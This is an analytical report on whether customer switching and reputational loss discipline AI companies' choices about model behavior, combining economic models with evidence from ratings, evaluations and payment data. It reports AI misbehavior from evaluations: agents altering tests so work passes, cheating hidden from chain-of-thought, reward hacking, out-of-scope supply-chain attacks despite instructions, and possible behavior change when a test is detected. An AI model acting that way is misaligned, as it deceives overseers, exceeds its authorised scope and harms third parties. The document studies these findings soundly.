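# Whether market competition and reputational damage discipline AI companies' choices about model behavior

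## State the claim so that it can be tested

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train large AI models and sell access to them. They decide how readily a chatbot agrees with a user who is wrong, what it tells a teenager in distress, and whether it will help a stranger look for weak points in a computer network. One view is that the market already keeps these decisions in check, because customers can switch to a rival and public anger costs a careless developer money. This is called *market discipline*, which means that a company changes its conduct because it has lost customers, investment or staff, or expects to. If the effect is strong enough, outside control over how developers train and correct their models would add little.

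In that form, the argument is hard to test. Almost any good conduct fits it, and a defender can explain almost any bad conduct by saying that the market has not responded yet. A testable version has to specify which decisions the market should influence, by what mechanism, and how large a loss would be needed to change them.

### What a developer decides

*Model behavior* means what a model says, does and refuses to do. Developers shape it at several points, but mostly in training. A model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. The developer then trains it further with examples and ratings of its answers, which makes highly rated kinds of answers more common. If raters like flattery, the model learns to flatter, a fault researchers call *sycophancy*. Some developers also train on written principles. Anthropic calls its version "constitutional AI". WIRED's *Anthropic's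 Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI* reports that Amodei, the company's president, gave the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an example of a suitable text.

After training, the developer can write instructions that the model receives before each conversation and add filters, separate programs that block certain requests or answers. It then decides whether and when to release the model. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists what a responsible company does at this stage: it tests the system's safety and security, studies the likely social effects, drops projects that don't meet a high standard, and delays release until it has established that the system poses no risk to customers or the public.

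All of this takes money and time, and it rules out some products. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote, thought responsible development would probably cost companies something, and warned that they might never earn it back through higher sales or avoided lawsuits. A company can therefore gain by skipping a test or releasing a product a month early, and the market disciplines it only if it loses more than it gains.

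### The claim and the people who make it

At a WIRED event in December 2025, Daniela Amodei made a clear case that the market rewards safer AI. She drew on Anthropic's dealings with its business users, more than 300,000 startups, developers and companies. "No one says, 'We want a less safe product,'" she said. She compared Anthropic's reports on its models' weaknesses to a carmaker's crash tests. The footage is alarming, but a buyer who learns that the carmaker improved the car because of the test may well choose it. Companies now build daily work around AI, and she saw no reason for them to pick a competitor whose model makes more things up or produces more harmful content. On this account, Anthropic's products set a minimum standard that rivals have to match, and WIRED described the resulting market as somewhat self-regulating.

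An older form of the idea appears in TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, where Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive and Daniela's brother, argued that the way Anthropic competes can set off a "race to the top" on safety. *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025) provides some outside support, reporting for Fortune that the company's focus on safety was helping it win large business customers. Daniela Amodei credits the same focus with keeping staff, who by then numbered over 2,000, up from 200 a few years earlier. That growth is weak evidence because the whole sector was hiring, and as the company's president she is not a neutral source on why people like it.

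The strongest version of the claim is more general and comes from the economics of product safety. Askell and colleagues summarize it as a chain of conditions. The company knows how safe its product is, and buyers know too, either before release or from seeing the harm afterwards. Buyers prefer safer products, so they refuse an unsafe one or pay less for it. News of the problem spreads and damages the company's reputation. If the company looks far enough ahead and expects to deal with the same customers repeatedly, it then has a selfish reason to invest in safety. This argument is probably right for many ordinary products.

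None of these people concludes that the market is enough. Daniela Amodei made her remarks while disagreeing with the Trump administration's hostility to AI regulation. Rogelberg (2025) reported that her brother told *60 Minutes* he was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies" and wanted more regulation. The claim that the market rewards safety is therefore separate from the stronger claim that outside control is unnecessary, and Anthropic's leaders hold only the first.

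Daniela Amodei has since qualified even that. In an interview that McDowell (2026) published for Stanford's business school, she said that safety and revenue had been in complete alignment "until pretty recently", because businesses are averse to risk. She thought the two had begun to diverge because models were improving so fast. Her example was Anthropic's decision to hold back a new class of model, Mythos, over its potential use in cyberwarfare. She said that customers wanted it and that telling them to wait was uncomfortable, and she attributed the decision to the company's mission.

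In that example, Anthropic was cautious although its paying customers wanted the opposite, so its caution cannot count as market discipline. Askell and colleagues model companies as caring only about profit to isolate what incentives alone would produce, though they recognize that staff at real companies often care a good deal about the effects of their work. Good conduct by an AI company is therefore weak evidence of market discipline unless we can show that expected losses caused it.

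### The objection from harm to others

The main objection to the argument is that buyers have much less reason to pay for the safety of strangers than for what they get themselves. *External harm*, which economists call a negative externality, is harm to people who are neither customers of a company nor investors in it. Askell and colleagues illustrate it with a 2018 recall of over 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles for a possible brake fault. A brake failure can hurt not only the driver, who is a customer, but also a pedestrian who may have no dealings with Volkswagen.

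Daniela Amodei's crash-test comparison looks weaker in this light, because the dummy in the test represents the buyer. Car safety also depends on more than buyers' preferences. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also profit from speed, do not race to the bottom on safety. The answer they find most plausible is that regulation, liability law and market forces act together. An established industry's safety record is therefore poor evidence of what market forces do alone.

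The people an AI product harms can be far removed from the people who buy it. A court system buys software to predict which defendants will reoffend, and the defendants suffer from its errors. Generated text may wear down people's trust in what they read online, a loss so diffuse that nobody could attribute it to one developer. Future generations can't respond to harm by withdrawing their business from today's companies. Microsoft took the objection seriously enough to ask for regulation of its own facial recognition product, because without liability or rules against misuse, safeguards might cost a company more to build than it gets back from them.

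One decent reply is that the same fault often harms both customers and strangers. Suppose an *agent*, an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using software tools, diverts computing power to unauthorized work. The customer who pays the bill will object, and a developer that fixes the fault for that customer also reduces the risk to everyone else. Another decent reply is that a large enough disaster would also hit the company's own customers. Askell and colleagues grant this, but add that companies could still give such harms too little weight. A business customer that bears a tiny fraction of a worldwide risk has a correspondingly tiny reason to pay to reduce it, and it benefits anyway if another customer pays. How much the interests of customers and strangers overlap is a question of fact, and probably the most important one for the claim.

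### Leaving, complaining and losing trust

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called the two basic responses of a dissatisfied customer *exit*, which means leaving, and *voice*, which means complaining in the hope of improvement. Markets work mainly by exit, though complaints usually accompany it. A complaint carries more force when the customer could leave, but where leaving is easy, many who might have complained have already left.

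For an AI company, exit means that a person cancels a subscription or a business sends its requests to another developer's model. Voice means criticism, such as screenshots on social media, an angry letter or a newspaper story. Voice costs the company very little until it persuades other customers to leave, prospective ones not to sign, investors to demand better terms or engineers to take jobs elsewhere. The *reputational penalty* is the future profit that a company loses because others trust it less. It excludes fines, damages and the cost of repairs. Courts and regulators impose the fines, so counting them would overstate market discipline.

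### Why a company keeps a promise that nobody enforces

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when the threat of losing customers is enough to keep a firm honest. In their model, this threat is the only restraint, because no court enforces contracts and managers care only about wealth. Before they pay, buyers can check only that a product meets some minimum quality, but they know which firm sold it to them and they share information at no cost. If a firm passes off one poor product as a good one, every buyer knows by the next period, and nobody buys the better grade from that firm again.

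Even this is not enough under perfect competition, because the price of a high-quality product only just covers its average cost. An honest firm therefore loses no profit if it loses future sales, while cheating brings a one-time profit. The firm cheats, and buyers, foreseeing this, refuse to pay for anything above minimum quality.

A price premium changes the outcome. Say that the good product sells for more than it costs, and that an honest firm earns an extra profit *H* in every period. At an interest rate *r*, that endless stream is worth *H*/*r* today. A firm that cheats collects a larger profit *C*, but only once, and since it arrives at the end of the period its value today is *C*/(1 + *r*). Honesty pays when

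*H*/*r* > *C*/(1 + *r*), which is the same as *C*/*H* < (1 + *r*)/*r*.

At an interest rate of 5 percent, the right-hand side is 21, so the firm keeps its word unless one period of cheating would bring in more than 21 times the profit of an honest period. This large margin explains why economists take reputation seriously.

This result implies that competition can weaken discipline as well as strengthen it. More rivals make it easier for customers to leave, but they also push prices toward cost, which shrinks the premium a firm stands to lose. Klein and Leffler find a partial substitute for that premium in money a firm has sunk into assets with no use elsewhere, such as brand advertising. An AI developer's name and its spending on past training runs may well serve the same purpose, though how much profit they protect is uncertain.

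The margin also rests on strong assumptions. If buyers cannot tell which firm made a bad product, the whole industry loses trust and the firm responsible bears only part of the loss. If information spreads poorly, people forget, or new customers who don't know the firm's record keep arriving, cheating becomes more profitable and the premium has to rise. A chatbot that gains users quickly will have many who never heard about last year's scandal. The model also covers only promises to buyers, so a firm in it has no reason to avoid harming anyone else.

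### Qualities that buyers judge before use, after use or never

In Klein and Leffler's model, buyers learn the quality of a product by using it, which is true of only some goods. In *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970), the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished *search* qualities, which a buyer can determine by inspection before purchase, from *experience* qualities, which a buyer cannot. His example of a search quality is the style of a dress, and his example of an experience quality is the taste of canned tuna. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), Darby and Karni added qualities that are expensive to judge even after purchase. Dulleck and his co-authors, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, credit them with the term *credence good* for such products. Medical treatment is the usual example, because a patient who recovers often cannot tell whether the treatment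 was necessary.

Customers can judge some qualities of an AI model more easily than others. Its price is on the website. Within minutes, a customer can tell whether its code runs and whether it has an irritating habit of refusing harmless requests. But if she asks for a summary of a contract because she has no time to read it, she will not notice a clause that the model left out. Flattery is even harder to judge because it feels like good service. And an ordinary customer never learns from her own use whether the model would help a stranger attack a hospital's computers. Klein and Leffler's mechanism fits code quality and refusals well, but for flattery and help with attacks, it works only if someone else finds out and tells the customer.

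### A condition for deterrence

In real markets, unlike in Klein and Leffler's model, outsiders do not always discover what a company has done, and when they do, most customers may stay. A simplified condition can allow for both possibilities.

Let *G* be the company's gain from a harmful choice, for instance the revenue from releasing a model two months early with less testing. Let *V* be the present value of its business, meaning all the profit that it expects in future, discounted to today. If everybody always found out and every customer left, the company would lose *V*, and it would refrain whenever *G* was smaller than *V*. Now let *d* be the chance that outsiders discover the behavior and trace it to the company, and *s* the share of its business that the company then loses. The expected loss is *d* × *s* × *V*, and the market deters the choice only if

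**G < d × s × V**

A hypothetical company has a business worth $50 billion and can gain $200 million from a harmful choice. Discovery would cost it 2 percent of its business, or $1 billion. If the chance of discovery is 30 percent, the expected loss is $300 million and the company does better to refrain. If the chance is 5 percent, the expected loss is $50 million and the choice is profitable. The break-even point is a 20 percent chance of discovery. At 5 percent, the company would have to expect discovery to cost it more than 8 percent of its business for the market to deter it.

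The condition is crude. It assumes that the company recognizes the choice as harmful and estimates the odds correctly, but Askell and colleagues point out that developers may be overconfident about their own systems. It also ignores any delay between the choice and the loss, and it counts staff departures only through the profit the company loses as a result. It leaves out lawsuits and fines, which would add to the right-hand side, to show what the market does without them.

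Even so, it distinguishes correcting a harmful choice from deterring one. Suppose the company that accepted the 5 percent risk is unlucky and the behavior becomes public. Now *d* no longer matters, and $1 billion of business is at stake. If a $200 million repair would keep those customers, the company will pay for it quickly and apologize. The market prompts this correction, but it did not deter the original choice and would not deter the same choice next time. Fast corrections after a scandal are therefore evidence about *s* and *V*, but provide almost no evidence about the choices that nobody has discovered. The company can also improve its position by hiding the behavior, which lowers *d*, instead of reducing the harm.

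The condition does not include the size of the harm. Size can matter indirectly, since a bigger disaster is easier to notice and may drive away more customers, but the loss can never exceed *V*. The invented company can lose at most $50 billion, whether it has done $60 billion of damage or a thousand times that. Askell and colleagues note the same problem, that a company that can lose no more than it is able to pay will tend to give too little weight to catastrophic risks. The gain has no such limit, and they argue that if one developer could leap far ahead of its rivals, the prize might be large enough that feedback from customers hardly mattered.

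### The questions that follow

Evidence can give at least a rough estimate of each term in the condition. The value of *d* depends on whether customers can see the behavior or learn of it from somebody who can. The value of *s* depends on whether they can leave, and so on *switching costs*, the money, time, data or habit that a customer gives up by changing supplier. It also matters whether customers care about the behavior, including when it harms only other people, because a customer who could easily leave may see no reason to. The fall in a company's share price after a scandal provides a partial check, because it reflects investors' estimate of the profit the company will lose. The size of the fall may depend on who was harmed.

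Competition may also push the other way. Fortune (2026) reported that Dario Amodei said in February 2026 that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure", and that its safety work made this harder to bear. In the condition, a close rival raises *G* because a developer may lose its lead with every month of testing. Researchers have used formal models of technology races to study how far this can reduce safety. The same rival also gives unhappy customers an alternative, which raises *s*. Which effect is larger may well depend on whether a chatbot insults its users or a model endangers people who have never used it.

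## Check whether customers can see the behavior

The deterrence condition depends on *d*, the chance of discovery. With most products, customers do much of the discovering by using what they bought. Users of an AI model can discover some kinds of behavior this way, but they could use the model every day for years without noticing others.

### What shows in one conversation, in many, or only under test

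Users can notice some faults in a single conversation without any expertise, such as when the model insults them, refuses to say how to kill a weed, or writes code that doesn't run. They can notice factual errors only if they can check the answer. The market argument relies on customers choosing models based on the behavior they notice. *AI #197*, a December 2026 newsletter issue by thezvi, gives an example. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, then the latest of the leading models, seemed to thezvi intelligent but a step back on many forms of usefulness, so thezvi continued to use mostly Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

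Other faults appear only across many conversations. A model that favors one political party may give a reasonable answer to every question, and the slant shows only when someone compares its answers to matched questions about both parties. Sycophancy is similar, because praise for any one business plan might be deserved. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in April 2026 that the phrasing of a user's message affects how sycophantic a model is, but a customer sees only the answer to the wording she chose. An unannounced change of model is even harder to notice, because she would need a record of the old answers to compare with the new ones.

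Detecting a change in a model's behavior can take a lot of evidence. Suppose an update raises the share of flattering answers from 10 to 12 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change by the usual statistical standard, a tester would need to collect about 3,800 answers from before the update and as many from after it, and judge each one for flattery. Ordinary users won't run a test that large, though researchers can.

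When a model deceives or acts beyond its authorized task, it often leaves no trace that a customer would see. For example, an agent told to make a program pass its tests might change the tests, and the customer would receive a program that passes. In July 2026, AISI described this sort of cheating in its evaluations of models' hacking skills, defining it as an action that is out of scope or against the rules and reaches the goal by an illegitimate shortcut. Every model it tested for cheating attempted it. Asking a model whether it cheated is a poor check, because the models did not reliably admit it and often left it out of their *chain-of-thought*, the working a model writes before it answers. AISI concluded that detection would probably require robust monitoring. Developers and large business customers can pay for that, but households can't.

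### How likely a customer is to meet a rare fault

Even a fault that anybody would recognize can escape a customer's notice if it is rare. Say that it appears on average once in 10,000 conversations, independently each time. The chance that a customer avoids it in all of *n* conversations is 0.9999ⁿ, so the chance of meeting it at least once is

1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

If a fault occurs at random in an average of one in 10,000 conversations, a customer who has 100 conversations has about a 1 percent chance of encountering it. A firm that has 100,000 has a 99.995 percent chance and should expect to encounter it about ten times. Someone who has ten conversations a day would take nearly two years, or roughly 6,900 conversations, to reach a 50 percent chance.

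But customers can also learn about a fault from each other. A million customers with 100 conversations each have 100 million conversations in total, so the fault appears about 10,000 times. If it is an insult, somebody will probably post a screenshot. So for conspicuous behavior, *d* can be close to 1 even when almost no customer sees the problem firsthand.

The chance of noticing a fault falls if people don't recognize it when they meet it. Suppose they notice it only once in every 100 appearances. The firm with 100,000 conversations then has a 9.5 percent chance of noticing it, and the customer with 100 has a chance of about 0.01 percent. Pooling helps much less, since most affected people don't know they have anything to report. Assuming independence can also mislead. If a fault appears only when a user mentions suicide, a firm that uses the model to process invoices will never meet it.

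OpenAI has published a real rate to compare with this invented one. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the counts from the model's *system card*, the report a developer publishes on a model's abilities, tests and weaknesses. In a simulation built on 54,218 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehavior and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, received 73. Astra was flagged about once in every 1,600 tasks. At that rate, a customer who gave it 100 tasks would have a 6 percent chance of encountering such behavior, though outside customers set different tasks and might not notice what OpenAI flagged.

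### Whether one model name means one product

A customer can learn from other people's experience only if they are all using the same thing. This is doubtful for *open-weight* models, because their developers publish the trained model, and any company with suitable computers can run a copy and sell access to it under its original name.

*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studies this market using data from AI Ping, a service that routes customers' requests among hosting companies. The data cover October to December 2025 and 29 hosts, 23 of which offered DeepSeek-V3.1, a popular Chinese model. The researchers combined a sample of request logs with listed prices and continuous measurements of speed. They also sent test requests to see which technical formats each host accepted and what happened when something failed.

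Hosts' listed prices for popular models mostly stayed close to the developer's own, but their services differed in other ways. Some hosts responded slowly to fewer than 0.3 percent of requests, while others approached 5 percent. Hosts also set different limits on text length, so one might process a long document that another could not. When a request failed, some hosts reported success and returned an empty reply. Performance also changed over time, so a customer's comparison of hosts might soon be out of date.

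The study therefore shows that services sold under one name can differ a good deal in speed, capacity and reliability. Li and colleagues did not test whether the services give the same answers or refuse the same requests. They list reasons why these might differ too: a host may compress the model to save computing power, train it further, add its own safety filters, alter the user's instructions or send requests to a related model. They cite a method for checking, which statistically compares two sets of answers, but few customers are likely to use it. Several of the researchers work for the AI Ping team, which they disclose as a possible conflict of interest. This matters most for their finding that routing requests among hosts saves money and time.

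If a hosted model starts giving dangerous advice, the customer may not know whether the developer trained it badly or the host removed a filter. That makes market discipline difficult, because Klein and Leffler's mechanism depends on the customer knowing which firm to blame.

### What developers publish about their own models

Buyers who can't judge a model by using it have to rely on someone else's account, and the most detailed one usually comes from the developer. Developers' system cards, which Daniela Amodei compared to crash tests, can include unflattering results, such as OpenAI's count of flags. But the developer chooses the tests, runs most of them and decides how to describe the results.

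*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that companies tended to publish many evaluations but often gave too little detail for others to repeat them. Only some let outsiders test a model before release. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so a buyer can't tell how much of a good score reflects questions the model had already seen. The format of system cards is also inconvenient. Free Systems' *Model Cards* project has turned them into trading cards so that people can compare models and find gaps in the reporting. System cards are also a poor guide to what happens after release, since companies rarely report their own incidents and may delay disclosing real ones.

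### Ratings by outsiders

The Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on how much they disclose. Its 100 indicators cover matters such as training data, risk evaluations and monitoring after release. In the 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged 40.69 points, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Part of the drop may come from stricter indicators, but companies also cooperated less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30 percent of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74 percent in 2024.

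A company can earn a high score by telling the public a lot, even if its model behaves badly. But gaps in disclosure still matter to buyers. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) pointed out that a firm buying an AI tool often cannot learn how the supplier tracks problems after release. In October 2026, the article still treated the 2025 edition as current.

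The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closer to a safety rating. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a company survey, with evidence up to June 3, 2026. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that Anthropic scored 2.66, a C+, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0, while xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33) failed. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C.

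These grades are for companies, and they combine test results with factors such as governance and whistleblower protection. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that they do not certify how safely any individual model performs in use. The grades also depend on the reviewers' discretion, because each reviewer chose how to weight the evidence, and at least one, David Krueger, is a fierce critic of the industry. The index can still help a buyer judge how far to trust a company's promises. The reviewers found that public statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from what their companies did, and they called stated commitments an unreliable proxy for safety practice. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped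 earlier commitments to pause development. A customer who chose a supplier for such a promise would have been relying on something the supplier could withdraw.

Ratings of the models themselves have begun to appear. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes one that the safety startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, with 17 benchmarks. One of them measures *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8 percent of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. Yet Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon performed best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in material they read. Knowing about differences this large would help a buyer, but Google's mixed results show why one grade for a whole company can mislead. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan,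 hopes the tracker will set off a "race to the top" on safety. It might, but the tracker is too new to have shown any such effect.

### What government testers can find

Government evaluators can test a model before release and with its safeguards off, which no customer can do. On September 28, 2026, AISI published such a comparison of OpenAI's models. The tests were simulated and affected no live systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on software outside the scope of the test in 29.2 percent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent of runs and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Astra still occasionally completed such attacks when AISI rewrote the instructions to state the permitted scope explicitly.

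A buyer who read only OpenAI's safety overview would have ranked the two newer models the other way round, because it described Astra as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorized scope. Both sets of results may well be correct, since OpenAI counted flags on coding tasks of the kind its own staff set, while AISI tested conduct during simulated hacking. The 29.2 percent figure also counts completed attacks, so some of the gap may reflect Astra's greater skill, though AISI found that Astra engaged in unauthorized attack activity more often too. A customer choosing a coding assistant might reasonably give more weight to OpenAI's result. The people whose software an agent might attack have more reason to care about AISI's, but they don't choose the model.

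Neither figure predicts what happens in ordinary use. OpenAI's normal safeguards should block the behavior that AISI saw, and AISI says its main limitation is that Astra may have behaved differently after detecting signs of a simulation. OpenAI acknowledges a similar limitation in its system card. AISI also says that reports of earlier incidents helped it decide what to look for, and that finding new kinds of failure remains an open problem. Expert testing therefore raises *d* mainly for behavior that someone has already thought to test.

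Test results also go out of date quickly. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Engadget) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Because the test measured what the model can do on request, it doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra attacks targets unasked as often as GPT-6 Astra did. Buyers may soon have another source of information. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the SI Force, a White House body for advanced AI, gave leading developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors. This pressure comes from government, and customers will benefit only if the auditors' findings become public.

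### Whether buyers act on the scores

There seems to be no published evidence that buyers act on any of these ratings. The most favorable indirect evidence is that companies that sell mainly to other businesses disclose far more than the rest. In the Transparency Index, these four companies earned on average about five times as many points as the others for openness about the data, labor and computing power behind their models. This fits the idea that business customers ask harder questions and suppliers answer them. But the index does not record what customers asked for, and Wan and colleagues attribute the spread in scores mainly to how much each company prioritizes transparency, not to industry-wide pressures.

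The largest developers, however, all ranked in the middle, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Wan and colleagues infer that such companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little incentive to earn a high one. They expect no improvement from current market forces on many of the topics where disclosure is poor.

Buyers' responses to information about speed are easier to observe. In the AI Ping data, 77.1 percent of default routing settings prioritized performance, such as faster responses, over the lowest cost. These customers clearly respond to measured differences between suppliers, but the reported choice was between speed and cost, so it doesn't show how they would treat a safety score. The rankings that reach business readers also often concern capability. For example, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026)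 announced a new leader in November on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which compares models' capabilities.

A direct test would follow customers after a safety rating changes. In the Future of Life Institute's index, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh between two editions, while Meta rose from sixth to fourth. If buyers use the index, xAI should have lost business relative to rivals of similar price and capability, especially among customers who knew about the grades. An experiment could also show purchasing managers offers that differ only in safety score and see which they choose. For now, there are only anecdotes. For example, thezvi preferred Claude Opus 5.5 and cited its usefulness, but that model cheated at a rate of 4.1 percent on Gray Swan's test of reward hacking, compared with 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra.

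## Measure how easily customers switch, and why they do

An AI company loses nothing if its customers discover a fault and stay anyway. The share of its business that would leave, *s* in the deterrence condition, depends partly on how hard it is to switch. Suppose a customer spends $500 a month correcting a model's mistakes and expects to use the system for two more years. A model without the fault would save it $12,000. If an engineer needs six weeks to make the switch, at $3,000 a week, switching costs $18,000 and the customer does better to stay and complain.

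The result is different if the firm already runs a second supplier's model alongside the first. Economists call this *multi-homing*, and it lets a customer easily move work from one supplier to another.

### What it costs four kinds of customer to leave

Software developers usually reach a model through an *API*, a connection that lets their program send text to the model and receive its answer. They pay by the *token*, a unit of text about as long as a short word. In principle, they can switch models by changing one line of code, but they have adjusted their *prompts*, the written instructions that go with each request, to the habits of one model and have to test everything again with the next. Aggregators such as OpenRouter reduce this work by offering hundreds of models through one API. *Routers* also pick a model for each request. The Stack (2026) reported that Ramp, which provides firms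 with payment cards and expense software, had launched a router. Ramp, which also publishes some of the best data on which AI suppliers firms pay, therefore has a commercial interest in the idea that switching is easy.

Switching is harder once a firm's staff or customers depend on a system with a model inside it. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports on an October 2026 survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Forty-seven percent said that their company had replaced the model in a working system during the past year while keeping the rest of the system. Of these, 70 percent said that the swap took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 36 percent said more than a month. Only 13 percent said that it took almost no effort. These figures may well understate how hard it is to leave a supplier, because they omit firms that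 decided against switching because of the work involved, and some of the swaps may have been upgrades to the same supplier's next model.

Fideres, an economic consultancy, expects switching to get harder as firms build workflows and agents around a single model. Contracts seem to be less of an obstacle. Businesses that had signed or seen contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic told Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, that customers have the stronger bargaining position and that the terms are not very restrictive. Customers that commit to unusually high spending can get a discount. This evidence is hearsay from an unknown number of businesses.

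An individual subscriber can cancel in minutes. She mostly loses her old conversations, the notes about her that some chatbots store as "memory", and her sense of how to get a good answer. Free versions of rival chatbots make switching easier because she can try one before she cancels. *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a working paper on US card payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which found that paying consumers often switch or cancel. But only 2.9 percent of consumers in the paper's baseline data paid for any of these services in April 2026. Someone who uses a chatbot for free can leave just as easily, but the company loses much less revenue when she does.

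People who use a model inside another product have the least choice. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) gives two examples: Google includes Gemini in Workspace, its office software, and Microsoft builds Copilot into its own products. An employee who dislikes Gemini can ignore it, but to stop her firm paying for it, she would have to persuade the firm to switch its email and document software too. A customer who contacts a shop about a refund and gets a chatbot can only switch to another shop, and she may not know whose model the chatbot uses.

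This last group is probably growing. Kharazian (2026) found in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that in October, customer support departments accounted for 13.3 percent of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department, up from 0.8 percent in June. Kharazian thought chatbots might explain the rise. A company that runs such a chatbot can switch models for all its users at once, which makes it easier for them to leave a model, but the company will switch for its own reasons.

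### How much customers move

The early evidence on developers comes from OpenRouter. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) collected daily usage figures for January to April 2025 and tracked the release of three new large language models (LLMs). Each gained users quickly, but growth leveled off within a few weeks. The new usage did not clearly come from rivals. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, usage of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell, while usage of competing models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta showed no obvious change. Usage of two new Google models grew, and usage of other models did not visibly fall.

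Fradkin noted that demand for a model can persist even when switching is easy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million tokens, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored higher on a coding benchmark, yet Claude kept more of the usage. Google's early limits on how much developers could use Gemini may account for some of this. Customers may also have seen some quality in Claude that the benchmark missed, or stayed for the brand or because their coding tools worked better with it. Such attachment strengthens market discipline by giving the supplier a price premium to protect, as in Klein and Leffler's model, but weakens it by making customers slower to leave when the supplier misbehaves.

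Fradkin also found multi-homing within apps such as the coding tools Cline and Roo Code, whose users sent requests to several companies' models. An app's users therefore differ in their choices, but each might still use only one model. OpenRouter's data also leave out ChatGPT's own app and overrepresent programming and chats with fictional characters.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced this preliminary study, using more OpenRouter data and adding records from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. The leading model on OpenRouter typically held first place for only a few months, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each led at some point in 2025. But in any given month, more than half of individual firms relied on a single model. The share using several grew from about 25 to 50 percent between mid-2023 and mid-2025, but most of those firms still sent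 over 90 percent of their requests to one model. Demirer and colleagues interpret this pattern as experimentation.

The number of models a firm runs can overstate how evenly it spreads its work. Messer (2026), in *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network*, cites a rise from 68 to 81 percent in the share of enterprises running three or more families of models, but nearly all of them could still depend mainly on one. Trying a second model does make a firm's threat to leave the first more credible, because the firm has already opened an account and learned how the second model behaves, so switching would take less work.

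The usual figure for individuals comes from *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026), whose main analysis covers 237 people surveyed in late 2025. Of the 170 who gave complete data, 82.4 percent had used at least two chatbots in the past six months, and 52.9 percent had used three or more. Awan and colleagues' conclusion that switching costs are negligible is stronger than their survey supports, because they recruited mainly through Reddit forums and professional networks, and nearly 80 percent of the people they describe used chatbots daily or almost daily. They also found a sign of habit, since people who had started with ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than people who had come to it from a competitor. Some of that gap may be due to selection, because people who liked their first chatbot had little reason to try another.

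Ramp's payment data cover far more customers and record what firms do. Ramp (2026) counts a firm as a supplier's customer in any month it pays that supplier any amount by card, invoice or bank transfer. The sample now includes more than 85,000 US businesses, but it misses free use and staff who pay from personal accounts. It also undercounts Google, because many firms get Gemini as part of Workspace. Technology companies are overrepresented, which may help explain why Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) put the share of US businesses paying for AI at more than two and a half times the government's estimate.

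Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reported that Anthropic took the lead in April, but Ramp then revised how it tracks both companies, and the figures from before and after the revision are not comparable. In the revised series, OpenAI was still about one percentage point ahead in April. Anthropic passed it in May, when 41 percent of firms paid Anthropic and 39.5 percent paid OpenAI, according to Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*. Anthropic's share rose to 42.4 percent in June (Ramp's *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs*, 2026) and 43.5 percent in July (Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*), while OpenAI's was 39.5 and then 39.7 percent.

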